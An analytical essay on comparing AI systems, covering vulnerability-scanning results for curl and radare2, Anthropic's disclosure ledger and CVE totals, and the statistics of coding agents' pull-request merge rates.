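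| When | System | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | AISLE | No comparable total | 5 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, run by a third party | 5 | 1 |
| By June 2026 | AISLE | No comparable total | 6 |
| August 2026 | Mythos and Codex Security | 0 | 0 |
| August 2026 | AISLE | 29 | 6 |
| By October 2026 | AISLE, full audit | No comparable total | 18 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 45 | 5 |

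### Stenberg's assessment of the May scan

After the May scan, Stenberg saw no evidence that "this setup" was better or more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. He wrote that the model might be a little better, but not enough to make a significant difference. He added that the earlier tools had led to more fixes, which was natural because they had "many more and easier bugs to find".

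That last remark weakens the comparison. The 200 to 300 fixes came from three tools that worked for months on code few such tools had searched before. The twenty or so bugs from Mythos Preview came from one scan after those fixes had been made. Stenberg's conclusion was reasonable for a maintainer deciding whether the new model would change much at curl, but without a scan of the same code by an older tool, it is weak evidence about the model itself.

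Later releases show that the May scan found so little even though there was more left to find. The releases of June, September and October fixed 52 CVEs, only one of which the May scan had found. Some of the other 51 may have entered the code after May, but one of AISLE's June finds dates from 2001. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) ranks another flaw among curl's worst in a long time. That flaw affects every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, according to Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026), so it was in the code during the May scan and the August ones.

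If even half of those 51 flaws were present in May, the scan found about 4% of the vulnerabilities it could have found. So Stenberg was right that the scan was unimpressive, and the earlier clean-up does not fully explain the poor result. AISLE did better on nearly the same code, with six CVEs in the June release, but it had been working on curl for much longer.

The scanning method may have limited what Mythos Preview found. The account of the scan describes reading and rereading source code, whereas the harness Carlini and colleagues used at Anthropic let the model run the program to test suspected flaws. Six months later, Anthropic's scanner produced nine times as many claims about curl, with test cases. The model may also have changed, so the increase may not be due to the harness alone.

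### The depletion model

A simple model shows how much order can matter. Suppose the code contains N flaws. One system searches it and finds each flaw with probability p₁, so it expects to find

N·p₁

The maintainers fix all of these, which leaves N(1 − p₁). A later system then searches the repaired code. Assume that its chance of finding a flaw, p₂, is the same whether or not the earlier system would have found that flaw. This is the independence assumption, and under it the later system expects to find

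N·p₂·(1 − p₁)

Suppose two equally good systems scan code with 100 flaws, one after the other, and each finds 60% of the flaws that remain. The first finds 60 and leaves 40, so the second finds 24. Judged by these counts, the first system would look two and a half times as good, although only the order of the scans differs.

Dividing the later count by 1 − p₁ corrects for this: 24/0.4 = 60. But p₁ depends on N, which nobody knows. With only the counts 60 and 24, all of these are possible:

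| Flaws at the start | Share the earlier system found | Share of the rest the later system found |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 71% | 100% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 200 | 30% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 3% |

The later system could be perfect, or it could be less than half as good as the earlier one. The two are equal only if

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the earlier and later counts. Here that gives 3,600/36 = 100. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many fish live in a stretch of stream. They net it twice, keep the first catch out of the water, and assume that both passes catch the same share of the fish present. With the same net and crew, that is often reasonable. For two AI systems, whether they catch the same share is the very thing the comparison is supposed to establish.

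The estimate for curl assumes that the three earlier tools found 250 bugs and that Mythos Preview's May scan found 20. If the code had about 270 findable bugs at the start, the May scan would have found about the same share of the remaining bugs as the three tools together found of the original total. That starting number now looks too low, since later searches found more than a hundred further problems, although some were probably in newer code. With 400 bugs at the start, the earlier tools would have found 63% and the May scan 13% of the remainder. But the 63% is the combined result of three tools over many months, so comparing it with one scan would be unfair even if the starting number were correct.

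The model also leaves out new code. curl's developers made 525 changes in the 70 days before the September release, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, his blog's archive page. If A new flaws enter the code between the two searches, the later system expects

p₂ × [N(1 − p₁) + A]

With 20 new flaws in the example of equal systems, its count rises from 24 to 36.

An earlier search leaves fewer flaws, but what it finds can also help later searchers spot those that remain. Stenberg writes that when curl publishes new CVEs, researchers immediately feed them to their models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. The May scan similarly used curl's list of past CVEs to guide a search for variants.

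### Correlated detection

Independence is rarely realistic, because some flaws are easy for almost any system to find. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and 50 are hard, and that both systems find 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each still finds 60% overall. The earlier system finds 45 easy flaws and 15 hard ones, leaving 5 easy and 35 hard. The later system would then find, on average, 4.5 of the easy ones and 10.5 of the hard ones, or 15 in total, instead of the 24 expected under independence.

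In general, the later system expects

N × [p̄₂(1 − p̄₁) − c]

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are average detection rates over all the flaws. The covariance, c, is positive when flaws that are easy for one system tend to be easy for the other. In this example c is 0.09, so the result is 100 × (0.24 − 0.09) = 15. The later count can vary widely even when both systems find 60 flaws in untouched code:

| Relation between the two systems | Earlier count | Later count |
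|---|---|---|
| Flaws easy for one are hard for the other | 60 | 33 |
| Independent | 60 | 24 |
| The same flaws are easy for both | 60 | 15 |
| Both find exactly the same 60 flaws | 60 | 0 |

The number of bugs a later system finds therefore depends heavily on how much it differs from the systems that scanned before it. This matters most when a system scans the same code again after the maintainers have fixed the bugs it found earlier. Its detection rates will be close to what they were before, so even a very good system may well find nothing.

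If the later system finds more than the earlier one, without new code or help from earlier finds, it must have the higher average detection rate, whatever N is and however strongly the two systems' detections are correlated. Under those conditions, scanning second cannot raise its count above what it would have found in untouched code.

### AISLE's six CVEs in August

The August comparison avoids several problems with the May one. Stenberg had announced the zeros before AISLE ran its system, so AISLE could not pick a weak baseline after seeing its own results. The maintainers, who had no competing product, decided which reports were real and which deserved a CVE.

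The order of the scans doesn't explain the result either. The Mythos and Codex Security runs just before AISLE's found nothing, so AISLE's system faced the same flaws they did. Both AISLE and Mythos had also searched curl in earlier months. AISLE's earlier rounds had led to fixes for eleven CVEs and dozens of other bugs, far more than the one CVE and twenty or so bugs from Mythos's May scan, so more of the flaws that AISLE's system finds easily had probably already been removed.

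Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same pattern in Linux, though Fort quotes no counts from him.

But Fort co-founded AISLE and is reporting on his own company's product. The public baseline doesn't prevent selective publication, because a company that read Stenberg's post, ran its tool and found nothing would have had little reason to announce it. Fort also gives no budget and does not name the model behind AISLE's system. AISLE says the system does not depend on one particular model, so it could have used one from Anthropic or OpenAI, in which case the result would reflect a better harness and more effort.

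Stenberg's post, as Fort quotes it, doesn't include the Mythos version, the prompt or the number of runs, so the effort behind the Mythos scan is just as uncertain. AISLE mentions important improvements to its product in late summer. If they came before August 24, AISLE was searching with a partly new system while the others may have been repeating earlier searches.

People may also have contributed to AISLE's result. Fort calls the system autonomous, but Stenberg says multiple AISLE engineers spent a lot of time and energy on curl over the year, and he credits a "team of skilled humans" behind the findings. The six-to-zero difference is therefore between whole systems, and the operator may have contributed a good deal to it.

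The 29 reports also need care, because the maintainers had assessed only part of them when Fort published. They had paused their assessments a few days before the release, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of September 5, 2026 that there was a long queue, mostly from AISLE, in which they already knew that some reports were true vulnerabilities. AISLE later described the rest of the 29 as valid minor bugs, apart from one false positive. The six CVEs may not all be among the 29, however, because Stenberg posted that number on August 25 and AISLE filed three of the six on August 26 and 27.

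Despite these problems, the August record is good evidence that AISLE's system found vulnerabilities that particular runs of Mythos and Codex Security missed, but it gives almost no information about which underlying model is better at finding vulnerabilities.

The order was partly reversed in November, when Anthropic's scanner searched curl a few weeks after AISLE's audit was released. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 claims as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. The scanner also sent 23 findings that it had labelled as ordinary bugs.

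AISLE found six vulnerabilities after Mythos had found none, and Anthropic's scanner found five after AISLE's audit. By November the maintainers were rejecting more borderline cases, so the scanner might have been credited with more under August's rule. Some of the five may have been in new code, and as far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic doesn't disclose which model the scanner uses. Still, the results are evidence that each system finds some flaws the other misses.

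Curl was clearly not running out of flaws. On October 24, ten days after the release with 24 fixes, Stenberg reported thirteen newly confirmed vulnerabilities in his weekly email.

### radare2 after an earlier clean-up

radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, provides a case where the later search found more. It has over a million lines of code and one main maintainer, who goes by the name pancake. As pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, recounts, early access to OpenAI's Daybreak had led to a clean-up early in the year, in which pancake fixed all the bugs. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner then sent 372 reports in the autumn. They came with test cases, and pancake found no false positives among them.

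pancake concluded that Mythos had found far more than OpenAI's tools. Depletion can't account for that, since the earlier clean-up should have lowered the later count. But a higher detection rate for the whole system is not necessarily due to the model. pancake gives much of the credit to Anthropic's private harness, which builds radare2 with AddressSanitizer, runs it, writes test cases and verifies the findings. pancake also thinks that the prompt submitted with the project helped a lot, and pancake had written that prompt with an OpenAI model. The account gives neither the number of bugs from Daybreak nor the budget of either search, and months of new code separated them.

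In the follow-up, pancake used several models to fix the reported bugs and look for the same patterns elsewhere, and one report could lead to another four bugs. The original 372 findings grew to roughly 1,500, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. Crediting all of those to the follow-up models would make them look far better than the scanner whose findings they started from.

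The same service sent about eight times as many reports to radare2 as to curl, mostly because radare2 has more code. Per 100,000 lines, it made at most 37 reports for radare2 and about 26 for curl, so curl's long history of AI searches affected the number of raw reports less than the totals suggest. The maintainers also classified the reports differently. radare2's maintainer, pancake, accepted them as real bugs and treated them as security findings. curl's team agreed that 41 of its 45 reports described real problems, but accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

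### Crossover designs

Medical researchers often handle order effects with a crossover trial, which gives every patient both treatments in random order. An evaluator could do the same with code by randomly choosing, for each project in a set, whether model P or model Q searches first. Both models would have the same harness and budget, and the maintainers would fix what the first model finds before the second one searches.

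Suppose each project contains 100 flaws, and that P finds 60% and Q 40%, independently of each other:

| Order | P finds | Q finds |
|---|---|---|
| P searches first | 60 | 16 |
| Q searches first | 36 | 40 |
| Average over both orders | 48 | 28 |

The averages differ by 20, which is also the difference between the 60 and 40 flaws that the models would find in untouched code. The model that goes second loses the flaws that both would have found. On average that loss is 24 flaws in either order, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other. It also cancels when detection is correlated, although the number lost is then different. However, the ratio of the averages is 48 to 28, or 1.7, while the true ratio is 1.5.

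The subtraction fails if one model gains more than the other from seeing its predecessor's fixes. Medical researchers call this a carryover effect and reduce it with a washout period, in which the first treatment wears off. Code fixes do not wear off, so the evaluator can instead give P and Q separate frozen copies of the same version and shuffle their reports before review. Frozen copies also show which flaws both models found. Sequential searches hide this overlap because the flaws the first model found are fixed before the second model searches.

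Picking a version of curl to freeze would be difficult. In a copy from August 2026, the bugs each system had found earlier would already be fixed. A copy from before autumn 2025 would still contain those bugs, but newer models may have been trained on the published fixes. It would be better to use current code from projects that no AI system has searched, and to finish all searches before anyone publishes a fix. The systems would also need to run without internet access, because curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public since October 26, and a connected system could look up what others had found.

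Reviewing the results would probably cost more than the searches. Curl's maintainers spent days of intense work on the 45 claims from Anthropic's scanner, when they were already struggling with reports from elsewhere. A crossover with three systems and five runs of each could easily produce several hundred reports. For many of them, test cases would settle whether the bug is real, but most of the disagreement in November was over which real bugs count as vulnerabilities. An evaluator could pay outside reviewers to apply curl's severity guidelines and ask the maintainers to check only a random sample of the reviewers' decisions.

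## Public vulnerability totals and vendors' ledgers

Firefox and curl are single projects, so one team's habits affect all of each project's numbers, whereas the CVE catalogue covers thousands of projects. Anthropic also publishes running totals of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source code under Project Glasswing, the programme that gave partners such as Mozilla access to Mythos Preview. Luck affects totals this large less than it affects a single scan, but the code, effort and counting rules still differ along with the model.

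### The yearly CVE total

By November 9, 2026, the catalogue had gained 93,450 CVEs that year, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck. Monthly disclosures roughly doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to counts by Google's threat researchers (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In June, notable organisations published about 1,550 CVEs of high or critical severity, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (Epoch AI, 2026).

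AI probably caused much of this rise, but the total does not show which models were responsible. *The First CVE Wave* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, looks for the sources of the increase. By May, CVEs for Google's Chrome browser were up 563% on the year before, and those issued by the code-hosting site GitHub were up 476%. GitHub's staff found that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of their volume. The increase evidently came from many people using many tools, and nobody can divide it among models.

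The total also depends on how many organisations issue CVEs and how readily they issue them. For example, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) links a jump in exploited CVEs from 2024 onwards to three security firms that began issuing many more CVEs for WordPress plugins.

### Lists of flaws credited to AI

A list of flaws that AI helped find seems better suited to comparing models. For the same half-year report, VulnCheck merged two such lists: Garrity's own list of CVEs traceable to Anthropic and the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of AI-assisted discoveries. Together they contained 1,061 CVEs. The report gives no rule for how much AI must contribute to a discovery for it to count.

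The merged list probably misses most of what AI found. VulnCheck's numbers imply that about 35,000 CVEs were published in the first half of 2026, about 11,000 more than in the previous six months. Even if all 1,061 entries on the list were from that half-year, they would account for only about a tenth of the increase. Either something other than AI caused the rest, or most AI discoveries aren't labeled as such.

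CVE records often don't name whoever found the flaw. The field for that name is optional, and *Never Emitted* (Syed, 2026) found it filled in for 46.9% of 4,889 records from the summer of 2026. GitHub left it empty in all 570 of its records, Microsoft in all 438, and the Linux kernel project, which issues its own CVEs, in all 416. A model used mainly to search the Linux kernel for flaws could find hundreds without being credited in any CVE record.

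The total also depends on the rule used to match records. In April, 75 CVE records mentioned Anthropic, 40 credited its researchers and one named Project Glasswing, according to a daily.dev summary of Garrity's work. By November, Garrity's list had grown to 442 CVEs, partly because it also draws on GitHub advisories, Linux code changes and a manual reading of other advisories.

When a credit exists, it usually names a company or a person. A credit to Anthropic could mean that the flaw was found with Opus 4.6, with Mythos Preview or by a researcher using neither. A credit to a person can give no sign that a model was involved. For example, the security researcher Naveen Sunkavally, whom Garrity quotes, found a serious flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ software and described the work as "80% Claude".

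Credits for fixing flaws have the same weakness. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found direct traces of AI tools in the fixes for 448 GitHub advisories. Claude appeared in 306 of them, GitHub's Copilot in 57 and OpenAI's Codex in 12. Claude's count is about 25 times Codex's, but according to the study, these counts should not be read as market shares, since some tools add their name to a code change much more consistently than others.

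VulnCheck used the merged list mainly to check whether attackers exploit AI-found flaws more often than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%, which VulnCheck considers close to the overall rate of 1.4%. But the two rates are calculated differently. The overall rate is the number of newly exploited flaws, including some that are many years old, divided by the number of CVEs published in that half-year, while the 1.3% comes from tracking one set of CVEs over time. With only 14 cases, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The similarity is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous AI-found flaws are, and no evidence of which model finds more of them.

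### Anthropic's ledger from candidate to patch

Anthropic keeps more detailed public records. Since May it has run a dashboard with totals for each stage of its open-source work, and a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software never appear there, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

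A finding begins as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone checks it. One of six outside security firms may then try to reproduce the problem, rate its severity and write a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers asked for every candidate. The maintainers may then fix the flaw, and they decide whether to publish an advisory.

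The May column below combines Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) with the dashboard's text from that day, which Coopersmith copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November column comes from the dashboard as Anthropic (2026) last updated it.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
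| Reviewed | 1,752 (only those Claude rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Identifiers | 88 patched flaws with at least one | 733 across all findings |

In May, Claude's total was 23,019 counting candidate flaws and 97 counting only patched ones, a ratio of 237 to 1. By November the ratio had fallen to 60 to 1. A rival with an identical record that published only its patched flaws would still look 60 times worse to anyone who compared its total with Anthropic's candidate count.

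The apparent rate of progress also depends on which stage is counted. Candidates rose by 65% between May and November, while patches rose more than sixfold. Neither increase measures an improvement in the models, because Anthropic had more time to scan and maintainers had five more months to write fixes.

The last row of the table counts different things on the two dates. The 88 were patched flaws that had an identifier of some kind, while the 733 are the identifiers themselves (230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories), for findings with or without a patch. One finding can have both kinds, and at least four findings on Anthropic's list have two CVEs each. Other flaws have no identifier because the maintainers shipped a fix without an advisory. The CVEs are also spread unevenly across projects, with the encryption library wolfSSL and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP accounting for about a quarter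 of those Anthropic has listed publicly.

Even cumulative totals can fall. The total number of findings reported to maintainers was lower in November than in October because Anthropic had discovered that many duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them.

### Who reviews what

The validity rate is the most informative number on the dashboard. Outside firms tried to reproduce 6,376 of Claude's findings and judged 94.2% of them real. This rate covers only the reports those firms saw.

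However, the definition of "valid" is broad enough to include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix because they fall outside what the project tries to defend against. Of the 45 claims that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl, 91% were real bugs, but curl accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities.

Severity ratings differ in a similar way. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% of them those ratings.

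The reviewed findings are also not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. No outside firm has reviewed the other 31,590 candidates. The share of Claude's candidates that are valid could be anywhere from 16%, if all the unreviewed ones are false, to 99%, if they are all real. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the unreviewed candidates differ from the reviewed ones.

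In May, Anthropic estimated that Claude had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws by assuming that reviewers would confirm unreviewed candidates at the same rate as reviewed ones. Claude had rated 6,202 candidate vulnerabilities high or critical, and reviewers had confirmed that rating for 1,094 of the 1,752 they had assessed, or 62.4%. Without the assumption, the number of serious flaws could be anywhere from 1,094, if none of the other 4,450 were confirmed, to 5,544, if all of them were. Reviewing a random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates would remove most of this uncertainty, because it would give the confirmation rate for the unreviewed group to within about five percentage points. Reviewers have already assessed more than four times that many candidates.

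Human capacity limits the later stages. Suppose reviewers can check 600 real flaws a month, and model P finds 1,000 while model Q finds 5,000. Both models will have 600 confirmed flaws at the end of the month, but Q will have a longer queue. Anthropic describes human review as the rate-limiting step in its own work. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity estimated in June that reporting all the May candidates would take about 2.4 years at the pace up to then.

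A change of policy can raise the count just as easily. About 60% of the net increase in reported findings between May and November went to maintainers without outside review. The same problem affects CVE counts for whole companies. Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that these counts reflect discovery, validation and the decision to publish.

### Searches that found nothing

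By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to 281 of them. The other 700 or more may have had no flaws that Claude could find, or candidate flaws still waiting for review. The ledger doesn't show which projects fall into each group because it omits scans that found nothing.

Without a list of everything searched, nobody can calculate how often a search succeeds. If one company scans 1,000 projects and finds flaws in 281, and another scans 50 and finds flaws in 45, the first will have the longer ledger, although it found flaws in 28% of its targets and the second in 90%. The second company might also have picked easier targets, which is another reason to publish the full list. Anthropic's dashboard also omits the cost of the scans, so readers can't tell whether a larger total came from a better model or more spending.

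### VulnCheck's criticism and Anthropic's explanations

VulnCheck considers the results of Project Glasswing underwhelming. The 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic are about 0.5% of the year's total, and it knows of only two that attackers have exploited. It counts 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September, and about 1,650 marked as duplicates. It also objects that Anthropic now leaves maintainers to do much of the checking. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had already found the low number of patches odd and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

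Anthropic had not responded to VulnCheck's criticism two days later, when Poireault (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Its earlier statements address some of the same points. In May it gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without an advisory, and many maintainers have more reports than they can handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates had been manually reviewed, and again blamed the shortage of people to validate them.

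VulnCheck's claim that fixes have stalled is doubtful. The dashboard's count of patched findings rose by 208 between September and November, from 421 to 629, while the ledger's count of fixes rose by 15. VulnCheck is right, though, that the two records do not match. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes full details, but that delay can explain little of the gap, because the dashboard already had 421 patches in early September and the ledger still had only 217 fixes eight weeks later.

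The duplicates don't support VulnCheck's argument either. Garrity reads them as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Such duplicates inflated earlier totals, but they don't show that anyone else found the bugs first. Garrity's September count of 18 findings that had a patch before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of that.

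The 0.5% share is a poor measure of Claude's ability because it leaves out flaws still awaiting review or publication, and probably most of those that partners found with Mythos Preview in their own software. Anthropic said that after one month partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. VulnCheck has a stronger case that the programme gives maintainers a lot of work and has led to few confirmed fixes so far. That would be a serious failing in a security programme, but even a model that is excellent at finding flaws could produce that result.

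### Lower bounds without rankings

Maintainers patched 629 of the flaws that Anthropic reported. This is good evidence that Claude models, with Anthropic's harness, budget and staff, can find at least several hundred real flaws in widely used open-source software. A single entry can show what kind of flaw they can find. For instance, one flaw in wolfSSL would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a bank's website, and Claude built a working exploit for it.

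OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 flaws in Firefox, and Anthropic's models found at least 629 in other projects. These totals can't show which vendor's models are better, because they are only lower bounds. Either vendor's models could have found more flaws that nobody has checked or published, and could find others with more searching.

Anthropic's records can't be used to rank its own models either. The dashboard pools Mythos Preview with other Claude models. For each ledger entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details, so that anyone can later confirm the details did not change. Those details include the project, the exact version of the code and the time of discovery, but Anthropic's list of them doesn't include the model. If Anthropic added the model and the cost of each scan, and listed the scans that found nothing, outsiders could at least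 compare Claude models on similar projects. To compare them with OpenAI's models, outsiders would need OpenAI to publish the same information, for targets that both companies had searched.

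## Comparing coding agents by their merged pull requests

The vulnerability ledgers leave out searches that found nothing. The public record of coding agents omits fewer failures because it includes work that projects rejected. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, combines a model with a harness built for programming. After the agent changes some code, it or its user can send the project a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change. Someone then merges the request into the project's code or closes it without merging.

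An agent's merge rate, the share of its pull requests that projects merge, looks like a measure of how well it performs in the field. PR Arena, a public leaderboard that Simon Willison describes on his blog, updates these rates every three hours.

### Raw merge rates in the AIDev dataset

Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from five agents: Codex, Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and Devin. *AIDev* (2026) describes a release of 932,791 pull requests to 116,211 repositories. Many studies analyse a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars.

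The table compares merge rates from three papers. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers the whole subset. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers only closed requests in projects with permissive licences that someone other than the request's creator had reviewed or commented on. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a later snapshot that runs to October 2025.

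| Agent | 33,596 requests | 7,156 closed requests with outside feedback | 71,677 requests, later snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | 82.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.5% | 52.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% | 65.4% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 50.8% |

Codex ranks first every time, but the order below it changes. Cursor drops from second to fourth in the later snapshot. The filter that Pinna and colleagues applied raises Copilot by 25 points, enough to move it past Devin, although the agent itself did not change.

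These pull requests all date from December 2024 to October 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models that these agents run now. Claude Code wrote only 459 of the 33,596 pull requests. By late October 2026 it was opening about five times as many public pull requests as Codex, according to estimates in Amplifying's *Agent Trends*.

### Task mix and Simpson's paradox

Projects merge some kinds of work more readily than others. Pinna and colleagues found that 82.1% of documentation pull requests were merged, compared with 66.1% of those for new features. An agent whose users mostly ask for documentation therefore tends to have a higher merge rate than an equally good agent whose users mostly ask for features.

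The difference can even reverse a ranking. Suppose agents P and Q each send 1,000 requests (the numbers are invented):

| Task | Agent P merged | Agent Q merged |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 680 of 800 (85%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| New features | 110 of 200 (55%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| All requests | 790 of 1,000 (79%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |

Q does better at both tasks but looks 13 points worse overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. With Q's mix of tasks, P would have had a merge rate of 61%, so the raw difference splits into

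−13 = (66 − 61) + (61 − 79) = 5 − 18

The 5 is Q's advantage on the same mix of work, and the −18 comes from the mix.

Stratification removes the second part. The analyst compares the agents within each task and then averages the differences, using the same weights for both agents:

difference = Σ wₛ × (qₛ − pₛ)

Here qₛ and pₛ are the merge rates for task s, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. In the example, Q leads by 5 points on both tasks, so the weighted average is 5 points whatever the weights. For real agents the weights matter. Pinna and colleagues found that Codex beat Devin by 83.0% to 45.6% on bug fixes, while Devin beat Codex by 64.7% to 59.6% on tests. Anyone who averages those differences has to state how much weight each kind of work gets.

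The mix of tasks seems to explain only a small part of the real ranking. Documentation made up 9% to 17% of each agent's pull requests in that study. Moving a tenth of an agent's work from features to documentation would raise its merge rate by only 1.6 points, while Codex leads Devin by 16 points. But these task labels are coarse. "Fix" covers both a misspelt variable and a fault that takes days to reproduce, and users may well give the two to different agents.

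Stratification also leaves less data in each group. Claude Code had the highest rate for documentation, 92.3%, but on only about 13 pull requests. Pinna and colleagues ran 64 comparisons between pairs of agents within tasks. Only six were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and five of those were about bug fixes.

A reversal of this kind occurs in AIDev, though for a different comparison. Some commits (saved sets of changes) carry a line crediting a co-author. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that within four of the five agents, projects merged pull requests with such a line more often than those without, by 41 percentage points for Copilot and 34 for Devin. When all five agents were pooled, projects merged only 53.8% of requests with the line and 79.8% of those without, which made human involvement seem harmful. The pooled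 result reversed because Codex wrote 65% of the requests, had a high merge rate and almost never added the line.

It would be tempting to conclude that co-authors help after all, but the agents' requests also went to different repositories.

### Repository fixed effects

Some repositories merge nearly all pull requests and others very few. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Acceptance was higher in repositories that had previously merged a larger share of other agent requests, rising from 33% to 84%. One Android app's repository received 41 of the requests, all from Codex, and accepted 95% of them. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) compared requests from agents and people in the same 280 repositories, and found that the variance in rejection between repositories was 2.4 times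 as large for agents' requests as for people's.

Fixed effects deal with this by giving every repository its own baseline. To compare P with Q, an analyst can fit

Mᵢ = αᵣ + βQᵢ + eᵢ

Mᵢ is 1 if request i ended in a merge and 0 otherwise. Qᵢ is 1 if agent Q wrote the request and 0 if P did. αᵣ is the baseline for repository r, which includes anything about the repository that stays constant, such as how strict its maintainers are. β is the difference in merge rate between the agents within the same repository, and eᵢ is everything else.

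With n_P requests from one agent and n_Q from the other, a repository's weight in β is

n_P × n_Q / (n_P + n_Q)

A repository with 10 pull requests from each agent gets a weight of 5. A repository with 500 from P and 1 from Q gets a weight of about 1, and a repository with 500 from P alone gets a weight of 0. Most of AIDev drops out of such a comparison because, by Russo's count, only 8.3% of the 2,807 repositories received requests from more than one agent.

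When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests only within the same repository and agent, Devin's 34-point gap for co-authored work fell to 1.6. Copilot's gap stayed at 36 points, then fell to 24 after they adjusted for the number of commits. More than half of Copilot's requests without a co-author line were drafts labelled as work in progress, many with a single commit. Among requests with several commits, the gap was 4.8 points and no longer statistically significant. But only 38 of those requests lacked the line, so the analysis could have missed an effect of 20 points.

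Adjusting for the number of commits can also mislead, because that number partly depends on the decision the analyst wants to explain. A maintainer who likes a change may ask for revisions, which add commits, while one who dislikes it may close it at once. Comparing only requests with the same number of commits can then hide a real difference between agents or create a false one. Adjusting for things settled before the request was opened is safer.

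Some studies, such as *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), instead use a random effect for each repository, which lets them keep repositories that have only one agent. This method assumes that how readily maintainers merge pull requests is unrelated to which agent a repository's developers use. That assumption is doubtful if, say, solo developers who merge everything prefer Codex.

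Clustering also makes it harder to judge whether a difference is due to chance. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports a difference between Codex and Cursor with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁶³, but pull requests from the same developer or repository are far from independent. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, estimated a correlation of 0.42 between merge outcomes for the same developer in a sample of Claude Code users. With that correlation, 100 requests from one developer provide about as much information about the overall merge rate as two or three requests from different developers. Even a tiny p-value does not rule out confounding.

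### Propensity scores and overlap

Stratifying by task, repository, language, size and date all at once would leave most groups with one request or none. A propensity score reduces these variables to a single number, which is the probability that a request came from Q rather than P, given its recorded characteristics:

e(x) = Pr(agent is Q | characteristics x)

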